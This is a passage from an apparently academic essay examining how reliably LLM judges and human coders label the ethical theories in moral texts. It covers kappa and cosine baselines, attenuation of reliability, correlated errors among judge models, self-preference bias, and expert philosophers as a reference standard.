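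| Person 1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 47.5% | 0.356 |
| Person 2 and GPT-4.1 mini | 55.9% | 0.465 |

The model's average kappa with the two people was 0.411. With only 59 answers, each of these kappas could easily be off by 0.15 in either direction, so the size of the gap between model and people is uncertain. (The MoralLens kappa, from eight responses, is even less certain.) One clear source of the gap is that GPT-4.1 mini chose "no verdict" for 40% of the answers, while the people did so for 15% to 19%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva think the model treated hedged advice as a refusal to judge.

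When they reduced the five labels to whether the narrator was to blame, the kappa between the model and the people rose to between 0.79 and 0.90, compared with 0.76 between the two people. But the percentages they report suggest that this two-way comparison left out some answers, probably those without a verdict, which were the kind the model had most trouble with.

These labels record verdicts, which an answer usually makes more explicit than its theory, so I expect theory labels to be harder to assign. The effect of merging labels should still apply to them. Evidence that a judge model can separate consequentialist from deontological texts, for example, does not show that it can recognise rule utilitarianism.

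Agreement also fell when the coders had to interpret more. Two people read 100 reasoning traces and marked whether the model had rechecked its conclusion. Their kappa was 0.90. It was 0.77 when they judged whether the recheck was a serious one that could have changed the answer. Kappa between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.75 for the first judgment and 0.66 for the second.

### What a cosine of 0.859 means

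Huang and colleagues checked theory labels against human judgment. Three graduate research assistants who had studied moral philosophy or ethics took a sample of the reasoning steps that GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model, had scored, and divided 100 points among the same five theories. After a training session, they worked from the same texts and definitions as the model. Each assistant scored 30 steps, including 20 that all three scored, for a total of 50 different steps. The mean cosine similarity between the assistants' scores and the model's was 0.859.

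Huang and colleagues call this moderate agreement at one point, and elsewhere they say that people have validated the scores. Whether 0.859 is good depends on what a useless coder would get. Take a coder who ignores the text and always answers 20/20/20/20/20. If a person gives 40/30/20/10/0, the calculation is:

cosine = (20 × 100) / (√2000 × √3000) ≈ 0.816

The table below adds two more bad coders. One ranks the theories in reverse order, and the other swaps the person's first and second choices.

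| Person's scores | Always 20 each | Reverse order | First two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0/0/0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 |
| 40/30/20/10/0 | 0.816 | 0.333 | 0.967 |
| 30/25/20/15/10 | 0.943 | 0.778 | 0.989 |

A coder who always answers 20 without reading anything can therefore score above or below 0.859, depending on how evenly the assistants spread their points. If the assistants' scores typically looked like 40/25/20/10/5, that coder would get 0.853, and GPT-OSS-120B would have done barely better.

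The consent form requires Huang and colleagues to keep the assistants' scores private, so they share them only on request. But they print 72 of the model's scores as examples, and against those the coder who always answers 20 would average 0.892. This is not the baseline for the reported figure, because the assistants scored a different sample and may have spread their points less evenly than the model did. Huang and colleagues probably encouraged an even spread, though, by telling the assistants to consider all five theories and warning them against all-or-nothing scores.

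The last column of the table matters even more for this study, because the study's main result, how often the leading theory changes between steps, depends only on which theory has the most points. A judge model that always swapped the first two theories would name the wrong leading theory every time, yet still get a cosine of 0.967 or 0.989 on the two more even sets of scores. How often the model and the assistants put the same theory first would be a better test of that result.

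The paper has better evidence for the judge model elsewhere. Huang and colleagues told three models to reason about 90 scenarios using each of the five theories on its own. GPT-OSS-120B gave the requested theory the highest average score in at least 99.6% of answers for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and in about 94% for the two contract theories. A coder who always answers 20 could not produce these results. But a model told to reason as a Kantian will probably use Kantian vocabulary, so the result shows that GPT-OSS-120B recognises theories a writer sets out to display. It is much harder to classify a sentence like the one about promises, whose writer had no theory in mind.

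The assistants also judged whether each change of theory between two steps was logically justified, and said yes in 94.4% of 90 judgments. Huang and colleagues count this in the model's favour, but it is only the share of yes judgments and doesn't measure agreement. GPT-OSS-120B had rated all the transitions on the same question, and its average score was about 0.19 out of 1. Nearly all of that average comes from the 16% to 18% of answers in which the theory never changed, each of which scored 1. For answers with at least one change, the average must have been between 0.01 and 0.03. The model apparently rated almost no change of theory as justified, while the assistants accepted almost every one they judged.

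### A rating that followed its own instructions

Huang and colleagues also built a measure of how consistently an answer sticks to one theory:

consistency = (stability + (1 − drift) + (1 − entropy)) / 3

Stability is the share of steps led by the answer's most common leading theory. Drift is the share of moves between steps that change the leading theory. Entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, is how evenly the points are spread. To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B rate the coherence of 113 answers from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with the measure at 0.961.

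The prompt largely determined the model's ratings. It included the theory label for every step and told the model to give 80 to 100 to answers that kept one theory and 20 to 50 to answers that switched. This is nearly the same rule that the consistency measure applies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say that the correlation is not independent validation. Entropy was the one component that the prompt did not reveal, and its correlation with the ratings was only 0.436.

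The submitted version of the paper had reported 0.715 because the researchers had matched some ratings with the wrong answers. Some of the rated texts were two models' answers spliced together. Most readers would have accepted that figure as respectable support for the measure.

The three assistants also rated coherence, without seeing the theory labels. Their averages were 81.2 for answers that kept one theory, 81.3 for answers that switched some of the time and 81.2 for answers that switched at every step. On the 36 answers where the model and the assistants had definitely read the same text, the model's averages for these three groups were 92.0, 64.7 and 60.4.

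Huang and colleagues distrust the rating form, so they don't conclude from the ratings that readers fail to notice or don't mind when an argument changes theories. The form specified how much the assistants should lower the score for each switch, but only 23 of the 90 ratings fell in the prescribed range. The assistants used only nine different scores and gave 80 in 35 cases. The three averages differ by only 0.10 points, although random variation alone would produce a difference of about 1.6. For 19 items, the category printed on the form did not match the researchers' records.

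So the human ratings are not good evidence for or against the measure. They would hardly have been better evidence if the assistants had followed the form more closely, because they would then have tracked the measure partly as a result of the instructions, as the model's ratings did.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it, with the same coder or a different one. It limits how strongly a label can correlate with anything else. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for the loss, known as attenuation:

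observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Suppose a researcher compares deontological labels with a questionnaire on whether some acts are always wrong. Suppose also that the true correlation is 0.50, and that the labels have a reliability of 0.60 and the questionnaire 0.80. She will observe a correlation of about 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.80) ≈ 0.35. Even if the true correlation were perfect, she could expect to observe no more than 0.69.

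When two coders use a yes-or-no label equally often, kappa equals the correlation between their labels, a common estimate of reliability. The two coders of promises agreed on 90% of the texts, but their kappa was about zero, so their labels should correlate with nothing.

Averaging the grades of more coders reduces error if their errors are random. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single coder's grade was 0.571, below the usual threshold, while the average grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.802. But averaging does not remove an error that every coder makes, and the reliability formula counts that error as part of the true score.

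That is why reliability cannot show that a label is right. Two coders who mark every text containing the word "duty" as deontological will agree perfectly, but they will both mislabel a text whose writer mentions her duty only to dismiss it. Coding by computer makes this kind of agreement easy to produce. In the pilot by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, labelled each text three times and gave 95% to 97% of the texts the same label every time. But its most common label was the misdefined contractualism described earlier, so it was consistently applying a category with the wrong name.

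Norman and colleagues found something similar when judge models compared two answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated, with a reliability above 0.95. But Qwen favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both positions. A model that always chose the first answer would get a perfect reliability score. Newer models were usually less biased, but GPT-5.4, from March 2026, still favoured one position about 58% of the time. Agreement with people also varied between tasks, with the kappa for GPT-OSS-120B ranging from 0.441 on one benchmark to 0.880 on another. A good result on one kind of text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model labels ethical theories.

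Agreement between two different coders is better evidence than one coder's agreement with itself, because two coders are less likely to make the same mistake by accident. How much better depends on how independent the coders are. Coders who learned from the same manual can share its errors, and models trained on similar text can also share errors that don't come from the manual.

A correlation with a different measure can provide evidence of validity, but only if the two measures don't depend on the same irrelevant factor. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, judged moral dilemmas alone and in groups. A model's utilitarian score was its rating, from 1 to 7, of how acceptable it was to break a moral norm for the greater good. The researchers then showed about 1% of the models'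 arguments to 112 Americans recruited online. Each argument went to two people, who rated how far it supported a utilitarian approach. Their average ratings correlated at 0.581 with the models' scores.

Keshmirian and colleagues call this correlation of 0.581 moderately strong. It may understate the relationship, because an average of two quick ratings is probably not very reliable. If the reliability of that average were 0.60 and the models' scores contained no error, the true correlation would be 0.581 / √0.60 ≈ 0.75. The correlation was positive for five of the six kinds of dilemma, ranging from 0.529 to 0.698. For the sixth, about harming someone as a means, it was −0.393, but this was based on only six arguments.

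The two numbers may be correlated because both reflect the models' verdicts. The models' scores are verdicts on an act, and their arguments defend those verdicts. If an argument supports sacrificing one person to save five, a reader could call it utilitarian because of its conclusion, without attending to its reasons. Psychologists made this mistake when they took acceptance of the sacrifice for concern about the greater good. If readers did the same, the correlation would be high even if nobody had identified any utilitarian reasoning. To rule this out, the researchers would need arguments that reach the same verdict for different reasons.

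### Disagreement that belongs to the text

Low agreement may sometimes be the correct result rather than a fault in the coders or the codebook. If the promise sentence fits rule utilitarianism, Kantian deontology and contractualism equally well, three careful readers who must each choose one label may choose three different ones without any of them making a mistake. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) similarly concludes, for a very different task, that the judgments on which annotators agreed only modestly were partly ambiguous or subjective.

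I think this reply is right about many moral texts. It also means that trying to raise kappa can make the coding less valid. If a researcher added the rule "always code promises as deontological", the coders would agree at once, but only because they had stopped reporting that a sentence about a promise can fit several theories.

But anyone with a bad codebook can give the same reply, so it needs evidence. One check is to give coders some of the same texts again later, as the drug discovery researchers did with five questions. If one coder answers "Kantian" both times and the other answers "rule utilitarian" both times, they are reading the sentence differently, but if each keeps changing labels, they are more likely to be guessing. Another check is to ask each coder whether the other's label is also defensible. Two philosophers would probably say yes about the promise sentence. One Reddit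 reviewer flagged 19 rewrites and the other flagged eight, with only one in common, and this check might well have shown that one of them had misunderstood the question.

Plurality also can't explain every gap in agreement. The two people who sorted verdicts in the Reddit study read the same ambiguous answers as GPT-4.1 mini, yet they agreed with each other more than with the model. The texts may account for some of the disagreement between the two people, but they don't account for the model's heavy use of "no verdict".

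Even where the reply succeeds, it doesn't justify the usual way of reporting results. Suppose one coder labels 60 of 100 sentences that appeal to a promise as Kantian, another labels the same 60 as rule utilitarian, and both labels fit. A report that 60% of the writers reason as Kantians would then depend on which coder the researcher hired. With a code for appeals to a promise, the two coders would agree without either changing their mind.

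## Errors that judge models share

A researcher who asks models from three companies to code each text, and keeps the labels they agree on, is relying on the models to make their mistakes on different texts. If all three mislabel a text in the same way, their agreement will still look like confirmation. Disagreement doesn't always indicate a mistake either, since two philosophers may label the promise sentence differently and both be right.

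### How many coders a panel is worth

To measure how far mistakes overlap, a researcher compares each coder's labels with a reference standard and writes down 1 for every wrong label and 0 for every right one. The correlation between two coders' lists is 1 if they go wrong on exactly the same texts, and 0 if one coder's mistakes say nothing about the other's. For *k* coders whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

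effective number of coders = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) takes its formula from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The average of *k* coders' lists has 1/*k* of the variance of a single list if the lists are independent. A correlation of *r* between the lists multiplies that variance by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, so the average is only as steady as one from *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent coders. With three coders and a correlation of 0.6, that number is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6), or about 1.4. Seven more coders of the same kind would raise it only to about 1.6, and no number of them could raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

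*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The models' errors correlated at 0.56 on one set of comparisons and 0.60 on another, so on each set the three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On the first set, they were right 91% to 93% of the time but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

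The effective number describes how much an average varies, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. To see how shared errors affect votes, suppose a codebook has two labels, three models all mislabel the same 6% of texts, and each model also makes random mistakes on 4% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on nearly 10% of the texts, and their errors correlate at about 0.59. When all three agree, they are wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for three independent coders with the same error rate.

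Kohli found a similar gap with nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those shared answers were wrong. If the models had made errors independently, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models together provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

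### The same verdict for different reasons

Models also resemble each other in the moral reasons they give. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, people and models judged 500 short items from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 each on commonsense morality, duties and excuses, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models. Three of the models were leading commercial ones from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), which the study calls frontier models, and four were smaller open ones.

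The frontier models matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of the items. For the first three kinds of item, people and models also chose codes for their reasons from a fixed list. The codes for commonsense items were ten principles adapted from Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. A coder could choose several. The table shows how well the codes matched, using Jaccard overlap in the first two rows and simple agreement in the others.

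| Codes | Frontier models with each other | Open models with each other | People with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.265 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.632 | 0.537 |
| Reason, justice items | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.727 | 0.648 |

In all four rows, people matched the models less well than they matched each other. This counts against the explanation that the frontier models match each other so well because their choices contain less random variation than people's. If that were the reason, a person should match a model at least as well as they match another person, since only one of the two would be adding random variation. The last column includes the weaker open models, so the gap may be smaller for the frontier models alone.

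People and models differed most clearly in how they coded the status of excuses. Each of these items pairs a duty with an excuse for not doing it, and the codes were "impossible to fulfil", "irrelevant", "morally right" and "morally wrong". People chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9%), while both frontier models (57.0%) and open models (55.8%) most often chose "morally wrong". In one item, somebody asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. The people and models all rejected this excuse, but two of the three people marked it irrelevant, presumably because the toll is the same for a stolen car, while all the models marked it morally wrong.

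Stealing a car is morally wrong, so the models may share a reading of this item rather than an error. In another item, someone says they needn't walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. All three people marked this excuse irrelevant, but several models marked it morally wrong, which is harder to defend. On items about duties and excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9% of their choices), and models cited it much less. If judge models did the same when coding, a whole panel could overlook the promise in a text.

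However, the study doesn't show that they would. Its models gave reasons for their own verdicts and did not code reasons that other people had written. A utilitarian philosopher who never appeals to promises may still recognise that appeal in somebody else's essay, and a model may be able to do the same. The status codes come closer, because the excuse is another person's text, but they record whether the excuse is good rather than what kind of reason it gives. A direct test would give people and models the same written justifications and compare their codes with a reference standard. Researchers don't seem to have measured the correlation of errors for theory labels in this way, so nobody knows whether it is closer to 0.2 or 0.6.

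### Reacting to moral words

Several models could misread the same text because they react to its moral vocabulary instead of the reason it gives. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, asked models whether sentences were deontic, meaning that they express an obligation. The researchers then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked again. These are the shares of everyday sentences, which the researchers had classed as containing no obligation, that four models from 2024 called deontic:

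| Model | Without the added word | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2% | 88% |

Three companies made these models, so a panel drawn from all three would usually have agreed that the altered sentences were deontic. Even "must not" had the same effect, with GPT-4o again at 98%.

Not all of these answers are mistakes, because "you must take an umbrella" does grammatically express an obligation, even though nobody has a moral duty to carry one. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence requires compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. So for these two models, much of the effect came from a loosely defined label. In another test, four labelled examples and an instruction to reason reduced the average share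 across six models from 88% to 28%, while the share for sentences about real duties stayed at 95%.

"Deontic" is not a theory label, but judge models could all make the same mistake in response to the word "duty", and a vote among them would not correct it.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked inside three small models from 2024 for a distinction between rules and consequences that went beyond vocabulary. Shi trained a classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity to tell questions about rules from questions about consequences. It was always right on new questions that followed the templates it had learned from. On 32 freshly written questions, it got only 59% right, while a simple keyword search got 75%, a difference of just five questions. The classifier also fell to 52%, close to guessing, on a set where both kinds of question began with the same words. Shi avoids naming theories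 because separating the two kinds of question shows only that a model distinguishes two ways of asking.

Neither study included a model newer than 2024, so current judge models may be less dependent on such words.

### Common training and common mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same internet text and adjust them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the resulting mistakes are, using 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set (about 13% would be expected from random choices) and 60% on the second (about 33%). This measure suits codebooks with many labels, since two coders can both be wrong but choose different labels.

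Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Newer results from Hossain and colleagues fit this pattern. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models, but only at 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones.

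This evidence does not prove that common training data causes the shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 models' errors in rough numerical estimates correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 on its more robust measures, with no clear difference between models of the same family and models of different families. It notes that similar training text could produce this pattern, but so could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error.

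The answer key for theory labels is open to dispute. Suppose human coders put every appeal to a promise under utilitarianism, and three judge models put them all under deontology. The models' "errors" would be highly correlated even if deontology was the better label.

The way researchers define an error can also inflate the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. But the study defined error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so two forecasters who both say 50% make identical errors whatever happens, even if they have nothing else in common.

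### Favouring text like one's own

Judge models may also rate text differently when it resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding mainly to the text rather than to the model's name.

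*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed prose style as a cue by having ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared pool. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they no longer favoured their own. Labels reading "self" or "other" changed the scores, whether or not the labels were true. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found no preference for a judge's own model family after controlling for answer quality. This control matters because a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

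Goel and colleagues found that judge models favor models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Nine judges from 2024 marked other models' answers right or wrong without an answer key. The score a judge gave a model correlated with how similar their mistakes were, at 0.84 on average and at 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

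These studies concern quality scores, whereas a theory label doesn't rate an answer as good or bad. A judge model that labels its own answers therefore has less opportunity to favor them, but it may repeat its own confusions. For example, a model that writes about equality when its argument depends only on the number of lives might later label that argument egalitarian. A different model with the same habit would make the same error.

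### What the usual remedies remove

A majority vote removes mistakes that one coder makes alone. In the invented example, it would reduce the error rate from nearly 10% to about 6.4%, because the models' random mistakes rarely coincide. The vote would still be wrong on the 6% of texts that mislead all three models. If the three coders' errors were independent, the vote's error rate would be below 3%. The majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Giving more weight to the more accurate models raised the figure only to 72.2%.

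A group of similar judges can also decide a vote without raising the panel's average correlation. The majority of Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges was wrong on 319 comparisons, and removing one group with similar errors corrected 104 of them. In a separate experiment, the researchers altered the reference labels so that one group was often wrong together. The effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority had become less reliable.

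Choosing models from different families is meant to remove errors that come from one company's data or methods. In practice it removes less than one might hope. The errors of Kohli's models correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two judges have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, then:

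P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

One study used classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 open models to measure how often two models both accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them.

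If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and *r* is 0.36, the formula predicts that they share errors on about 9.8% of false claims. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces that share to about 8.2%, while keeping *r* at 0.36 and lowering each judge's error rate to 15% reduces it to about 6.8%. A researcher choosing a second judge may therefore do better with a more accurate model than with one from another company.

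Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent, but the panel can be less accurate than a few strong models alone. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an effective number of only 1.4 but scored 93.3%.

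Barring models from coding their own output removes only the errors that arise when a model reads its own text. Powdthavee (2026) applied this rule in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, a study of moral dilemmas in nine languages. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini coded a sample of answers by six models from 2024 and 2025. The main code placed each answer's reasoning on a five-step scale from "liberal philosophical" to "institutionally diagnostic", which roughly means reasoning from how well the institutions involved work.

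Under this design, answers by Llama, DeepSeek and Grok had three possible coders, while answers by Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini had only two, and the pair differed for each model. An apparent difference between Claude's reasoning and Gemini's could therefore be due to a difference between their coders.

The judges in Powdthavee's study agreed too little. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.492, well below the 0.70 that Powdthavee had set in advance, so the planned test became an exploratory one. Where the judges disagreed, Powdthavee used the lowest of their codes to avoid favouring the hypothesis. As described, this rule lets one judge's code override the other two. It may have contributed to the 74% of answers about institutions that received the lowest possible code.

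Low agreement doesn't show that the judges' errors were independent. Judges can disagree on half of the texts and still make the same mistake on many of the others. Only models labeled the texts, so comparing their labels could not reveal a mistake that all of them made.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. A researcher could similarly ask whether a text's main reason is an outcome and, separately, whether it is something other than an outcome. But if both models consistently misclassify a promise as an outcome, they will answer yes and then no, and the check will not detect the error.

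### Human coders share errors too

A defender of judge models can reply that human coders' judgments are not independent either. Training may raise coders' agreement partly by teaching them the same mistakes. René Weber and colleagues suspected that a lack of independence explained the high agreement in earlier studies of moral content.

In the study by Park and colleagues, people also reacted to moral words, but much less than GPT-4o did. Both rated how strongly everyday sentences expressed an obligation, on a scale from 0 to 5. When a sentence contained a word like "must", people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

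Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. The formula converts these figures to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets. However, the comparison favors people because the reference standard was the majority answer of the same 100 people, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. A small team that has trained together may also be less independent than 100 separate annotators.

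So the reply is partly right. Comparing model labels with human labels can reveal an error that models share because of their training, since human coders may not make it. But if the error is in the codebook, human coders who follow the codebook will repeat it, and the two sets of labels will agree closely. In the pilot where GPT-4o mini found so much contractualism, the mistake was in the definition, so human coders working from the same prompt would probably have found it too. A reader who knew Scanlon's theory could have spotted the mistake before anyone coded a text.

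## Trained philosophers as the standard of comparison

One safeguard against mistakes like the one about contractualism is to have philosophers label the texts, and then to score judge models against those labels. This will work only if philosophical training helps people code moral reasoning and trained people agree on the labels.

Training should help most when the clue to a theory is the structure of the argument rather than its vocabulary. Suppose a town wants to cancel a bus that only one disabled man uses, and somebody writes, "You can't take away one man's only way of getting about so the rest of us can save $5 a year." An untrained coder might notice the money and choose utilitarianism, or notice the man's disability and choose care ethics. A coder who has read Scanlon will see that the writer refuses to let many small savings add up to outweigh one large loss, which is typical of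 Scanlon's contractualism. She will also know that this is not conclusive, because a deontologist could say that the man has a right to get about, and a utilitarian could think that the savings are too small.

### Whether experts choose the same theory

In the software engineering paper *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30 one-sentence scenarios about everyday choices to three professors with expertise in ethics and to 16 models. The models dated from 2023 to 2025 and ranged from Llama 2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each scenario, the professors and models had to say whether utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics applied best, whether the action was acceptable under that theory, and why.

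The main measure is the share of respondents who chose the most popular theory for a scenario. It averaged 73.3% for the models. For the experts, Migliarini and colleagues give no average but report that the share was often around two-thirds.

Two-thirds sounds like substantial agreement, but three people can hardly avoid it. If each of them picks one of three theories at random, there are 27 equally likely outcomes. All three people agree in 3 of these outcomes, exactly two agree in 18, and nobody agrees in 6. So:

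expected share = (3 × 1 + 18 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3) / 27 = 17/27 ≈ 63%

Over 30 scenarios, the average for three random choosers would usually fall between 56% and 70%, and it would be higher if they all tended to favour the same theory. The experts' figure is therefore weak evidence that they shared a standard. When two of three experts agree, only one of the three pairs agrees, which is the rate expected by chance.

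Sixteen random choosers would average about 46%, because a large group is less likely to agree on one theory by chance. The models' 73.3% is well above that, so they had much more in common than the experts did. They may have shared a habit, such as choosing deontology whenever a scenario involves the law.

The 73.3% is also not a rate of agreement with the experts, although a reader of the abstract could easily take it for one. To compare the two groups, Migliarini and colleagues looked at whether the models agreed with one another on the scenarios where the experts agreed with one another. They give no overall figure for how often the models chose the experts' theory, but they do print three examples:

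| Scenario | Models' most popular theory | Experts' most popular theory |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a postal clerk give out queue numbers when the system fails | Utilitarianism (7 of 16) | Virtue ethics (2 of 3) |
| Donating a small amount to Wikipedia after a request for funding | Utilitarianism (8 of 16) | Utilitarianism (3 of 3) |
| Handing the police a wallet with €1,000 and no ID | Deontology (12 of 16) | Deontology (2 of 3) |

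The experts all chose the same theory for the Wikipedia scenario, though one of them wrote in explanation that "all theories could apply with different reasons". This is probably the most useful judgment in the table, but in this format it counted only as a vote for a single theory. Another expert chose deontology for the wallet scenario and explained that nobody would judge you, so "it is just the way you are", which many coders would call virtue ethics.

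Migliarini and colleagues interpret the experts' disagreement as legitimate pluralism, meaning that several theories can be suitable for judging the same action. This is plausible, since all three theories can approve of handing in a wallet. But random guessing would produce similar numbers, as would three professors who each had a favourite theory. If the pluralist interpretation is right, most scenarios have no single right answer, so the experts' choices cannot serve as an answer key for this task.

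The experts probably disagreed because the scenarios describe actions and contain no reasons. They had only situations to label, whereas a coder of justifications has at least one sentence of somebody's reasoning to work from. They might have agreed more if the person with the wallet had written a reason, such as "It isn't mine." Unfamiliar material doesn't explain the disagreement, because all three professors had co-written one of the two papers that introduced and revised the questionnaire on which the scenarios were based.

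One part of the study comes closer to coding. The researchers read 180 of the models' explanations, nearly all a single sentence long, and found that over 90% supported the theory the model had named. But they had excluded outliers by hand, and each model had named its theory before explaining it. The result doesn't show that a philosopher, or another model, could identify the theory from the explanation alone.

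### Writing criteria instead of labels

Researchers can also use philosophers' knowledge without asking them to label anything. *MoReBench* (2025), the benchmark from which Huang and colleagues took their five theories, recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy. About 64% had a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and relevant professional experience. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one expert wrote at least 20 criteria for a good moral analysis and weighted them by importance, and a second expert reviewed the list. This produced 23,018 criteria.

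A separate set of 150 dilemmas has 30 for each of the five theories. The researchers told the experts to reason only within their assigned theory. Experts who disagree about ethics can do this equally well, because they don't have to decide which theory is correct or which one fits the case.

This design also removes the decision a coder has to make. Suppose a criterion in the Kantian set is "notes that the patient has not consented". A contractualist's or a utilitarian's answer could also meet it. A text can therefore score high on the Kantian set, because it contains what a Kantian would want to see, without being Kantian.

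The researchers checked their judge models against two experts, who independently decided whether answers by three 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, met each criterion. Agreement between the experts had a kappa of 0.75. The researchers then picked one of the two at random as the reference standard for 7,176 decisions. GPT-OSS-120B, also from 2025, had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" decisions) of 76.29 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 77.46 but cost about 80 times as much.

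*MoReBench* gives no score for the second expert on this scale, but there is a way to estimate one. If two coders say yes equally often, then:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

The second expert would therefore have scored about 87.5, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 76.29, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. This comparison overstates the gap, because 76.29 is the lowest of five scores for different groups of answers. GPT-OSS-120B still probably matched the expert less well than another expert did, even on yes-or-no questions about whether a text makes a particular point.

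Theory labels often follow the writer's verdict, and another check addresses this fault. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a good analysis supporting one choice, and another group wrote one supporting the opposite choice. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 on the experts' criteria. The scores therefore seem to depend on the reasoning rather than the conclusion, though 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a small preference for one side.

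Philosophers' criteria are not a perfect standard for reasoning either. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar compared philosophers' criteria with those that models wrote for the same dilemmas. On 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, covered 88% and 89% of the philosophers' criteria, as scored by GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024, covered 81%, so this measure may be too lenient to separate strong models from weak ones.

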